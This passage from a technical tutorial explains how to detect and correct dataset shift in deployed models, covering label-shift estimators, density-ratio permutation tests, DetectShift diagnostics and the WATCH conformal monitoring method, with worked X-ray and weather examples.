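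The remaining assumption is that the table is invertible, which for two classes means the true-positive and false-positive rates differ. If they were equal, the model would flag the same share of X-rays however many patients had pneumonia. With many classes, the table is also not invertible if the classifier never predicts a rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, or merging classes it cannot tell apart.

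### Testing for the shift and correcting the model

Under the same assumptions, the label proportions have changed if and only if the prediction frequencies have changed. The team can therefore test for label shift by comparing those frequencies in held-out training data and deployment data. With 1,000 inputs from each, the rise from 17% to 31% is 7.3 standard errors, and with 100 from each it is 2.3. If the team is only guessing that the change is label shift, a difference in frequencies still shows that the distribution of inputs has changed, but equal frequencies no longer show that the label proportions are the same.

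Retraining with w follows the same procedure as other importance-weighted training. A quicker option is to keep the model and adjust its probabilities:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) p(k|x),

where the sum runs over the classes k. In the example, this multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 3/0.78 = 3.86. A probability of 0.50 becomes 0.79, and the point at which pneumonia is more likely than not falls from an old output of 0.50 to 0.21.

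Adjusting the outputs requires calibrated probabilities, while retraining does not. But the adjustment may be safer for a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights lose most of their effect during long training, and the adjustment does not depend on training.

### When the model separates the classes badly

The formula divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so a small difference magnifies sampling error. The next table compares the model above with a weaker one that has rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The true share of pneumonia again rises from 10% to 30%.

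| | Rates 0.8 and 0.1 | Rates 0.5 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in training | 17% | 41% |
| Flagged in deployment | 31% | 43% |
| Change in standard errors, 1,000 inputs from each | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Standard error of the estimated share, exact rates | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Same, with rates measured on 1,000 training examples | 0.03 | about 0.25 |

With the weaker model, an estimate of 30% is compatible with anything from almost no patients having pneumonia to more than half having it. The weight for pneumonia is the share divided by 0.10, and its standard error is 1.6 even if the team knows both rates exactly.

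Poor separation therefore makes label shift hard to detect and correct. A large label shift reduces the effective sample size less than a large covariate shift can, because w(y) cannot exceed 1 divided by the class's share of the training data. If pneumonia rose from 0.1% to 5% of patients, its weight would be 50, but the effective sample size would still be 29% of the training set. The bigger problem would be measuring the true-positive rate, because 10,000 training examples would include only about ten patients with pneumonia.

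The error bound of Lipton and colleagues reflects both problems. Their bound on the squared error of the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, but grows as the inverse square of the table's smallest singular value. That value is near 0 when the table is almost non-invertible, and even a perfect classifier can raise it only to the share of the rarest class. The smallest singular value is 0.077 for the better model above and 0.014 for the weaker one. A team can calculate it from training data alone and use it to choose between classifiers. Lipton and colleagues set all weights to 1 when this value falls below a chosen limit. They also recommend collecting equally many training examples of each class where possible.

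The team can carry this uncertainty into later steps. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) puts a confidence interval around every entry of the table and every prediction frequency, then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight that fits all the intervals. For the better model, a simplified version with intervals of two standard errors around the two rates and the share flagged puts the share of pneumonia between 21% and 41% and its weight between 2.1 and 4.1.

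They tested the weights in conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. Sets based on a single BBSE estimate contained the correct label less than 90% of the time when samples were small or shifts extreme. Sets that allowed for the whole range of weights still contained it more than 90% of the time but were larger.

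### The original experiments

In 2018, Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using small two-layer neural networks as classifiers. To test detection, they removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation data and compared the network's predictions with those on an unaltered test set. When they removed nothing, the detection test's false-alarm rate stayed at its intended level. When they removed half of the fives, it had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves. Training the network longer increased the detection test's power further.

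They then drew new label proportions at random and compared BBSE with a version of kernel mean matching for label shift. BBSE's error fell faster as the dataset grew, and kernel mean matching could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. On very small datasets BBSE did worse, because it had to set aside half of the data to build the table.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared retraining with the estimated weights only to training without weights, and reported that the weights improved predictions. They trained these networks for ten passes over the data, so the results don't show whether weighting would still help after much longer training. They also created every shift by resampling, so label shift held by construction.

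### Later estimators

A 2019 method, Regularized Learning under Label Shifts, adds a penalty that stabilises the weights when the table is nearly non-invertible. Most of the later improvement, however, came from an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that Saerens and colleagues had proposed in 2002. It uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its table of errors.

1. Start with the training proportions of the labels.
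2. Adjust the probabilities for every deployment input to the current proportions, with the formula given above.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get new proportions, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

Suppose the X-ray model outputs calibrated probabilities of 0.47 for flagged images and 0.024 for the rest. The estimated share of pneumonia then rises from 10% to 16%, 22%, 25% and 28% over successive iterations, and converges to 30%.

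EM can use the difference between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99, which BBSE discards when it counts predictions, but EM needs probabilities that are correct for every class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, cite earlier experiments in which EM with good recalibration consistently beat both BBSE and its regularised version. Their alternative starts from the labels of the most confident predictions, then updates the proportions one input at a time, in order of decreasing confidence. It needs the most likely label to be right, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. They report lower errors than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where classifiers are accurate enough to supply many reliable starting labels. The X-ray model would not supply many, because fewer than half of its flags were correct in training.

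*Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes a 2023 method that allows both the density ratio model and the regression model to be wrong.

### Continuous labels

When the label is a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, w(y) is a whole function, and the table of predictions and labels becomes an integral equation:

r(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy.

Solving for w is difficult because averaging over y smooths out detail. For example, let y follow N(0, 1) in training and let x be y plus noise from N(0, 1). If w(y) is 1 + 0.5 cos(4y), some labels have become three times as common relative to others, yet r(x) stays within 0.01 of 1 everywhere. An error of 0.01 in r can therefore lead to an error of 0.5 in w.

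Liu and Guo control this with regularisation. Their method adapts kernel mean matching to label weights and requires w to be a smooth function of y. They prove that the error shrinks at the rate n^(−s/(2s + 2)), where s measures how smooth w is in the directions that the inputs reveal. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumption. For s = 1 the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

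They also prove that regression with the estimated weights can learn as fast as ordinary kernel regression, but only if the sample for estimating w is large enough. For s = 1, ignoring constants, 1,000 regression examples would require a million labelled training examples and a million deployment inputs to estimate the weights. The theory assumes that w has no component that is barely detectable from the inputs. This assumption excludes many changes like the cosine above.

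Tasche extends the EM algorithm to continuous labels, taking the input ratio r(x) as given. No step increases the KL divergence between the observed input distribution and the one implied by the current w. He does not prove that w itself converges.

### If covariate shift is the true cause

Suppose the model again flags 31% of X-rays, but this time because the hospital now admits more of the kind of patient the model tends to flag. As in training, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of unflagged patients have pneumonia, so the true share of patients with pneumonia is 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.024 = 16%. BBSE uses the same table and the same 31% as before, so it still estimates 30%.

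It errs because it treats the two rates as fixed. In this population the true-positive rate has risen from 0.8 to 0.90 and the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.20. Correcting the model then makes it worse by raising the probability for flagged patients from 0.47, which was correct, to 0.77. EM would make the same mistake. González and colleagues point out that when only the inputs change, the natural estimate is the plain average of calibrated probabilities. Here that average gives the correct 16%. In their experiments, no method handled every kind of shift they simulated.

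Lipton and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying BBSE early, even when label shift does not hold exactly. That is reasonable if the departure is small, but in this example the method nearly doubles the estimated share of pneumonia. Li and colleagues encountered a less extreme case with street scenes, training on images from Singapore and deploying on images from Boston. Even the true label weights gave prediction sets that contained the correct label less than 90% of the time. Allowing for a range of weights restored the 90%, but partly because the ranges were wide enough to compensate for the departure from label shift, and that margin shrinks as the sample grows.

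Knowing how the data arise can help a team choose between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift. Label shift is more plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is more plausible when the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer. Both can happen at once, for example when a winter outbreak coincides with a change in which patients the hospital admits. Tasche shows that if the weight is a product of a function of x and a function of y, the deployment inputs alone do not determine the two functions.

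## Checking that the weights account for the shift

If the weights are right, the weighted training inputs have the same distribution as the deployment inputs. The team can check this by repeating its test for shift with the weighted training data. With some labels from deployment, it can also test whether the relation between input and label has changed.

### Comparing the weighted inputs with deployment

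One simple check is to compare each feature's weighted average in the training data with its average in deployment. In the weather example, suppose the estimated weights raise the share of rainy training scenes from 5% to only 12%, while 20% of 1,000 deployment scenes are rainy. With 10,000 training scenes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 8-point gap.

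Kernel mean matching and unpenalised least-squares fitting match some averages by construction, so the check has to use other features. For example, the least-squares weights 1 + x match the average of x but not that of x². Squares and products of features are therefore worth checking, as are the outputs of the team's model.

A second domain classifier can find differences that nobody thought to list.

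1. Estimate the weights on one part of the data and rescale them to average 1.
2. On another part, train a classifier to separate training inputs from deployment inputs, with each training input's loss multiplied by its weight. Give both samples the same total weight.
3. On a third part, compute the weighted share of training inputs that the classifier gets right and the ordinary share of deployment inputs that it gets right. Average the two shares.

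When the weight is the true ratio, this average is ½ for every classifier. If a classifier labels a fraction a of the deployment inputs as deployment, it is right on that fraction. The reweighting identity implies that it also labels a weighted fraction a of the training inputs as deployment, so it is right on the remaining 1 − a. The two fractions add up to 1, so their average is ½.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) uses the same identity for classifiers that also receive the labels. Because the examples have unequal weights, it replaces the binomial test with a normal approximation, dividing the gap between the accuracy and ½ by its estimated standard error.

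In the Gaussian example with m = 1, the best classifier has an accuracy of 0.69 before weighting. Weighting by the square root of the ratio gives the inputs the distribution N(0.5, 1) and lowers the best accuracy to 0.60. Weighting by the true ratio lowers it to 0.50. A team that has capped or flattened its weights should expect an accuracy above 0.50, and can use it to measure how much of the shift remains.

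The second classifier should be a different type from the one that produced the weights. If logistic regression missed a curved boundary, another logistic regression on the same features will miss it too.

Passing the check is weak evidence that the weights are correct when the effective sample size is small. With 10,000 training inputs and the true ratio, the weighted average of x has a standard error of about 0.02 at m = 1 and 0.17 at m = 2. At m = 2, the team could not distinguish a weighted average of 1.8 from the correct value of 2, so a large shift also makes errors in the weights harder to find.

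### Why matching inputs is not enough

None of these checks uses labels, so the weights can pass despite a concept shift like the one in house prices. They can also pass when the team has corrected for the wrong kind of shift. In the X-ray example of label shift, weights based on the model's flag give the training data the same share of flagged X-rays as deployment, so a second domain classifier that receives only the flag does no better than chance. But only 16% of the weighted training patients have pneumonia, compared with 30% in deployment.

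### The Density Ratio Permutation Test

An ordinary permutation test assumes that both samples come from the same distribution, so it cannot test a ratio that differs from 1. *Density Ratio Permutation Tests* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) changes how the test shuffles the data. The null hypothesis becomes that q(x) is proportional to r(x)p(x), for a function r that the user supplies. If r is constant, this reduces to the ordinary test.

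The Density Ratio Permutation Test pools the two samples and reassigns the inputs to n_p training positions and n_q deployment positions. It draws each arrangement with probability proportional to the product of r over the inputs in the deployment positions.

Suppose each sample contains one road scene, and the pooled pair consists of a rainy scene and a dry one. The ratio is 4 for rain and 0.84 for dry weather, so the test puts the rainy scene in the deployment position with probability

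4 / (4 + 0.84) = 0.83.

The original probabilities also give 0.83. A dry training scene and a rainy deployment scene occur together with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the opposite arrangement has probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the result is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83. An ordinary permutation test would use 0.5, so the expected excess of rain in deployment would count as evidence against the weights.

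With more inputs, the probability of an arrangement under the null hypothesis is the product of p over all the inputs times the product of r over those in deployment positions. The product of p is the same for every arrangement, so it cancels, and the team can run the test without knowing p. Multiplying r by a constant doesn't change the result either, so the test cannot detect a missing sample-size factor. The team has to find that by checking the average weight.

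Large samples have too many arrangements to list, so Bordino and Berrett apply the two-scene rule repeatedly. Their algorithm randomly pairs training positions with deployment positions. For each pair, with input a in the training position and input b in the deployment position, it swaps the inputs with probability r(a)/(r(a) + r(b)).

To generate the comparison datasets, the algorithm runs some number of rounds of swaps on the original data to reach a starting arrangement. It then runs the same number of rounds from that arrangement separately for each dataset. The false-alarm rate is correct for any number of rounds, but with too few, the shuffled datasets resemble the original and the test loses power. When the inputs fall into a few categories, the algorithm can skip the swaps and draw the category counts directly from a known distribution.

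The test can use any statistic. Bordino and Berrett recommend a version of MMD, the distance between average kernel features. When the samples are the same size and the ratio averages 1 over training inputs, this version weights training inputs by r/(1 + r) and deployment inputs by 1/(1 + r). Under the null hypothesis, both weighted samples then have a density proportional to pq/(p + q). No weight exceeds 1, so a single training input with a very large ratio cannot determine the result.

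An alternative is to resample the training data by weight and run an ordinary two-sample test. Sampling with replacement produces copies of the heavily weighted inputs, which violates the test's assumption that samples are independent. Rejection sampling avoids copies by keeping each input with probability proportional to r, but it discards data.

In one of Bordino and Berrett's simulations, the training inputs followed N(0, 1) and the proposed ratio was exp(−4x²). Rejection sampling kept a third of the 250 training inputs on average. The permutation test used all of them and had more power to detect a wrong ratio. For the Gaussian mean shift, rejection sampling would not work without a cap, because the ratio has no maximum.

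The false-alarm rate is exact when r is fixed in advance. To test its own weights, a team can estimate them on one part of the data and run the test on another. The hypothesis is then that the estimated weights account for the shift, so rejecting an inaccurate estimate is not a false alarm.

Error in the estimated ratio causes false alarms when the hypothesis being tested is about something other than the ratio, such as whether the distribution of the label given the input has changed. Bordino and Berrett prove that the false-alarm rate can exceed its intended level by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of a deployment sample drawn with the true ratio and one drawn with the estimated ratio. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

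Suppose the estimated ratio implies a deployment mean of 0.9 when the true mean is 1. For a test at the 5% level, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 25% with 25 deployment inputs to 43% with 100 and 73% with 400. This bound is for the worst case over all test statistics, but it shows why a larger test sample requires a more accurate ratio. Bordino and Berrett's theory supports using far more data to estimate the ratio than to run the test.

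They also simulated a true ratio of 2x for inputs between 0 and 1, with 250 test inputs in each sample. The false-alarm rate was 9.5% when uLSIF estimated the ratio from 100 inputs and 6.5% when it used 2,000. Logistic regression on x caused more false alarms, and more data did not reliably eliminate them, because log(2x) is not linear in x.

### Testing whether the label given the input has changed

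Suppose the team obtains labels for a random sample of deployment inputs. If the label given the input has the same distribution as in training, then

q(x, y) = r(x) p(x, y).

The team can therefore test for concept shift by applying the Density Ratio Permutation Test to pairs of inputs and labels, with r still depending only on the input. Statisticians call this a conditional two-sample test. The team can also use the weighted domain classifier with the label added as a feature.

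In the X-ray example, that classifier can tell the samples apart. The best rule assigns patients with pneumonia to deployment and the others to training. It correctly classifies 30% of deployment patients and 84% of the weighted training patients, an average accuracy of 57%. With 100 labelled patients in each sample and the true ratio, the measured accuracy is on average 2.3 standard errors above chance, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the change about 73% of the time.

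To be useful, any such test has to make assumptions, for example that the relation between inputs and labels is smooth or that the team can estimate the ratio accurately. Lee and colleagues prove that if inputs and labels are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for all possible distributions has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given change. A single relation that varies fast enough could have produced both sets of labels, as in Ben-David's example.

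Lee and colleagues also show how to use tests of conditional independence, which check whether an example's origin helps predict its label once the input is known. One such test predicts both the label and the origin from the input, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This test works without importance weights but requires both predictions to be accurate.

Bordino and Berrett compared several conditional tests on a dataset of diamonds, with price as the label and six measurements as the inputs. They created covariate shift by favouring diamonds with near-average values of one measurement when drawing the second sample. For concept shift, they also favoured diamonds with low prices. Their own test used 80% of the data to estimate the ratio. The table gives results at the 5% level with kernel logistic regression as the ratio estimator.

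| Test | False alarms, sample size 2,000 | Detected shifts, sample size 200 | Detected shifts, sample size 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density Ratio Permutation Test | 3.0% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Weighted classifier, single split | 4.5% | 9.8% | 44.5% |
| Weighted classifier, cross-fitted | 5.0% | 16.8% | 71.5% |
| Weighted MMD, fast version | 6.0% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Weighted rank test | 5.0% | 31.0% | 97.3% |
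| Weighted rank test, debiased | 2.0% | 24.3% | 97.0% |

The rank tests, from Hu and Lei and from Chen and Lei, were the most powerful. But when the ratio was estimated with linear logistic regression, the ordinary rank test's false-alarm rate rose to 9.3% at a sample size of 2,000, compared with 3.5% for the permutation test. At a sample size of 200, every test missed most of the shifts, so failing to find a concept shift with a few hundred labels is weak evidence that there is none.

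### DetectShift: a separate test for each kind of shift

A conditional test of the label can show that covariate shift is the wrong assumption, but not whether label shift would be a better one. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) introduces DetectShift, which tests whether each of five distributions is unchanged: the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the distributions of the inputs, the labels, the inputs given the label, and the label given the inputs.

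DetectShift measures each change by a KL divergence of deployment from training. Domain classifiers estimate three of these divergences, using inputs and labels together, inputs alone and labels alone. The other two follow by subtraction, because

KL(inputs and labels) = KL(inputs) + KL(label given inputs) = KL(labels) + KL(inputs given label).

The X-ray example shows how to tell the kinds of shift apart using the five values. In both columns below, the model flags 31% of X-rays in deployment, up from 17%. The left column is for the case where pneumonia has become more common, and the right column is for the case where the hospital admits more of the patients whom the model tends to flag.

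| KL divergence | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | 0.154 | 0.059 |
| Inputs | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Label given inputs | 0.095 | 0 |
| Labels | 0.154 | 0.019 |
| Inputs given label | 0 | 0.040 |

The divergence of the inputs is the same in both columns, so a test on inputs alone cannot tell the two cases apart. With labels, the team can check which conditional divergence is zero. If the distribution of the label given the inputs is unchanged, the team can weight by r(x). If the distribution of the inputs given the label is unchanged, it should use the label-shift correction.

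Estimated divergences are never exactly zero, so DetectShift computes p-values. To test for shift in the joint distribution, the input distribution or the label distribution, it shuffles which examples are marked as training and which as deployment, as in an ordinary permutation test. To test the inputs given the label, it shuffles these marks only among examples with the same label, so the labels must be categorical or binned. To test the label given the inputs, it fits a model of that conditional distribution and replaces the deployment labels with random draws from the model.

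The last of these tests can exceed its intended false-alarm rate if the fitted model is inaccurate. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the expected total variation distance between the fitted and true label distributions for the whole test sample, a bound similar to Bordino and Berrett's. The other four tests keep their false-alarm rates at or below the intended level. A team that runs all five at the 5% level could still have up to a 25% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed, so it should use a stricter level for each.

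DetectShift needs labelled examples from deployment to train the classifier that uses both inputs and labels. If these examples are scarce, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training another classifier on the plentiful unlabelled inputs and using its output as a feature in place of the full input. This may reduce power but does not increase the false-alarm rate.

### Weighted conformal prediction

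The tests so far compare two fixed samples, but a deployed model receives new inputs continually, and the team may want to re-test the weights as each new label arrives. *WATCH* does this with weighted conformal p-values.

An ordinary conformal p-value measures how unusual a new example is compared with labelled calibration examples. Each example has a score, such as the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true label. The p-value is the share of scores that exceed the new example's score, with ties broken at random. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

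The weighted version counts each score in proportion to its importance weight. Suppose three calibration examples have errors of 1, 3 and 5, and the new example has an error of 4. Without weights, each of the four errors counts for 0.25. One error exceeds 4, and the new example's tie with itself adds a random amount of up to 0.25, so the p-value lies between 0.25 and 0.50. If the calibration weights are instead 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the new example's weight is 1, the example with an error of 5 has half of the total weight. The tie still adds up to 0.25, so the p-value lies between 0.50 and 0.75. An error of 4 is less surprising because the inputs that produce large errors have become more common.

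Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues developed for covariate shift in 2019, turns these p-values into prediction sets. A 90% set includes every label that would give the new example a p-value above 0.10. If the weights use the true ratio and there is no concept shift, the set contains the correct label 90% of the time.

Poor overlap can make these sets uninformative, even though the guarantee still holds. If the new input has more than 10% of the total weight, the usual cautious version, which counts ties in full, gives every possible label a p-value above 0.10, so the set contains all labels.

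### WATCH: adapting and re-testing continually

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns the sequence of p-values into a monitor by placing imaginary bets on them. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, and a bet on large ones multiplies it by 0.5 + p. If the p-values are independent and uniform, each factor averages 1, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

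If a change confines the p-values to between 0 and 0.5, betting on small values raises the wealth to 100 after about 21 examples. Prinster and colleagues divide their bets between small and large values, based on the earlier p-values.

WATCH runs two monitors. One uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance to its nearest neighbours. The main monitor scores the model's errors, so it needs the true label of each deployment example. It begins with equal weights. When the input-only monitor crosses a threshold, WATCH starts training a domain classifier on the incoming data and uses the classifier's estimated density ratio to weight the main monitor's p-values.

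From then on, the main monitor tests the joint hypothesis that the distribution of the label given the input is unchanged and that the estimated ratio is correct. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false. Prinster and colleagues use the input-only monitor to decide which.

| Input-only monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No evidence of change |
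| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift that the weights account for |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

One test of WATCH used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a dataset on health care costs in the United States. A neural network received 3,000 test examples in sequence, and a mild covariate shift began after the first 500. Ordinary conformal intervals, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, contained it even more often after the shift. An unweighted monitor still raised an alarm. On average over 200 runs, WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept their coverage close to 90% and raised no alarm.

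Prinster and colleagues tested a weighted and an unweighted monitor on CIFAR-10 photographs, brightening some of the images and averaging the results over five runs. Neither monitor raised an alarm on clean images. When fewer than half of the images had the mildest brightening, only the unweighted monitor raised an alarm. At medium brightness with 40% of the images left clean, the weighted monitor's wealth rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. The weighted monitor did raise an alarm at the strongest setting, with 30% left clean.

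Adapting to covariate shift did not slow the detection of concept shift. On the medical data, WATCH's weighted monitor needed an average of 116 examples after the change to detect it, and the unweighted monitor needed 115. A method that directly tracks how often the intervals miss the true value needed 537 with the same limit on false alarms. On two other datasets, WATCH needed 190 and 173 examples, while the direct tracking method needed 603 and 803.

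### The correction to the theorem

Versions 1 to 4 of the paper stated that weighted conformal p-values are independent whenever the weights are exact. Version 5 corrects this claim. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Claude Opus 5, a language model, to review the theory.

Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third equals the second if the first two differ, and is another fair coin toss if they match. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but the second helps to predict the third. When the second p-value is below ½, the third falls below ⅓ with probability 11/24 instead of ⅓. A bet that uses this pattern gains 8.3% on average even though the hypothesis is true, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

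The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. WATCH tests a hypothesis under which the observations are independent, so the condition holds and the correction does not affect the experiments.

After adaptation starts, WATCH compares every new example with the same calibration set, which makes the p-values depend on each other. Prinster and colleagues state that the theorem then applies directly only to the first weighted p-value. To restore the guarantee, the team would need a fresh calibration set for each new example, or one so large that its scores match their true distribution. With a few hundred calibration examples, the 1% limit on false alarms is therefore only approximate.

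### What to do after each outcome

If neither monitor raises an alarm, the team can keep the current model. If the input-only monitor alone raises one, the weights appear adequate, and the team can use them to estimate the error in deployment or to retrain. The model's error may still have changed. In the weather example, the average loss rises from 0.12 to 0.18, but correct weights keep the p-values uniform because the main monitor already accounts for larger errors in rain.

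An alarm from the main monitor alone is a sign of concept shift. No weights based on inputs can correct that, so the team would need new labels for training. But the input-only monitor may have missed a subtle covariate shift, in which case the main monitor would still be using equal weights and could raise an alarm even though the relation between input and label is unchanged. The team can check for this before discarding its old labels by training a domain classifier on all the recent inputs.

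If both monitors raise alarms, the ratio estimator may be too simple, or it may have seen too few deployment inputs so far. In a simulation by Prinster and colleagues, the main monitor raised an alarm when the estimator was a logistic regression, which could not represent the shift, but not when it was a neural network, which adapted to the shift. If a better estimator and more inputs do not help, the team should check the effective sample size and collect labels where training examples are scarce.

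The diagnosis can also be wrong when both alarms are correct. If the hospital admits different patients in the same month that a new strain changes who falls ill, both monitors raise an alarm and the rule attributes the whole change to extreme covariate shift. A label shift can produce the same pattern, because a rise in pneumonia changes both the inputs and the label given the inputs. In that case DetectShift may detect no change in the inputs given the label, and the team can correct for label shift instead of collecting a new training set.

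The team can look for a concept shift alongside a covariate shift by running a conditional two-sample test on the inputs that both samples cover well, such as those with an estimated ratio between 0.1 and 10. Restricting the test to these inputs limits the variance of the weights, but the test then misses any change confined to the excluded inputs.

The main monitor can also miss a concept shift that leaves the distribution of its scores unchanged. If a model used to overestimate every house price by $10,000 and now underestimates every price by the same amount, the absolute errors do not change. A score that keeps the sign of the error would reveal the shift.
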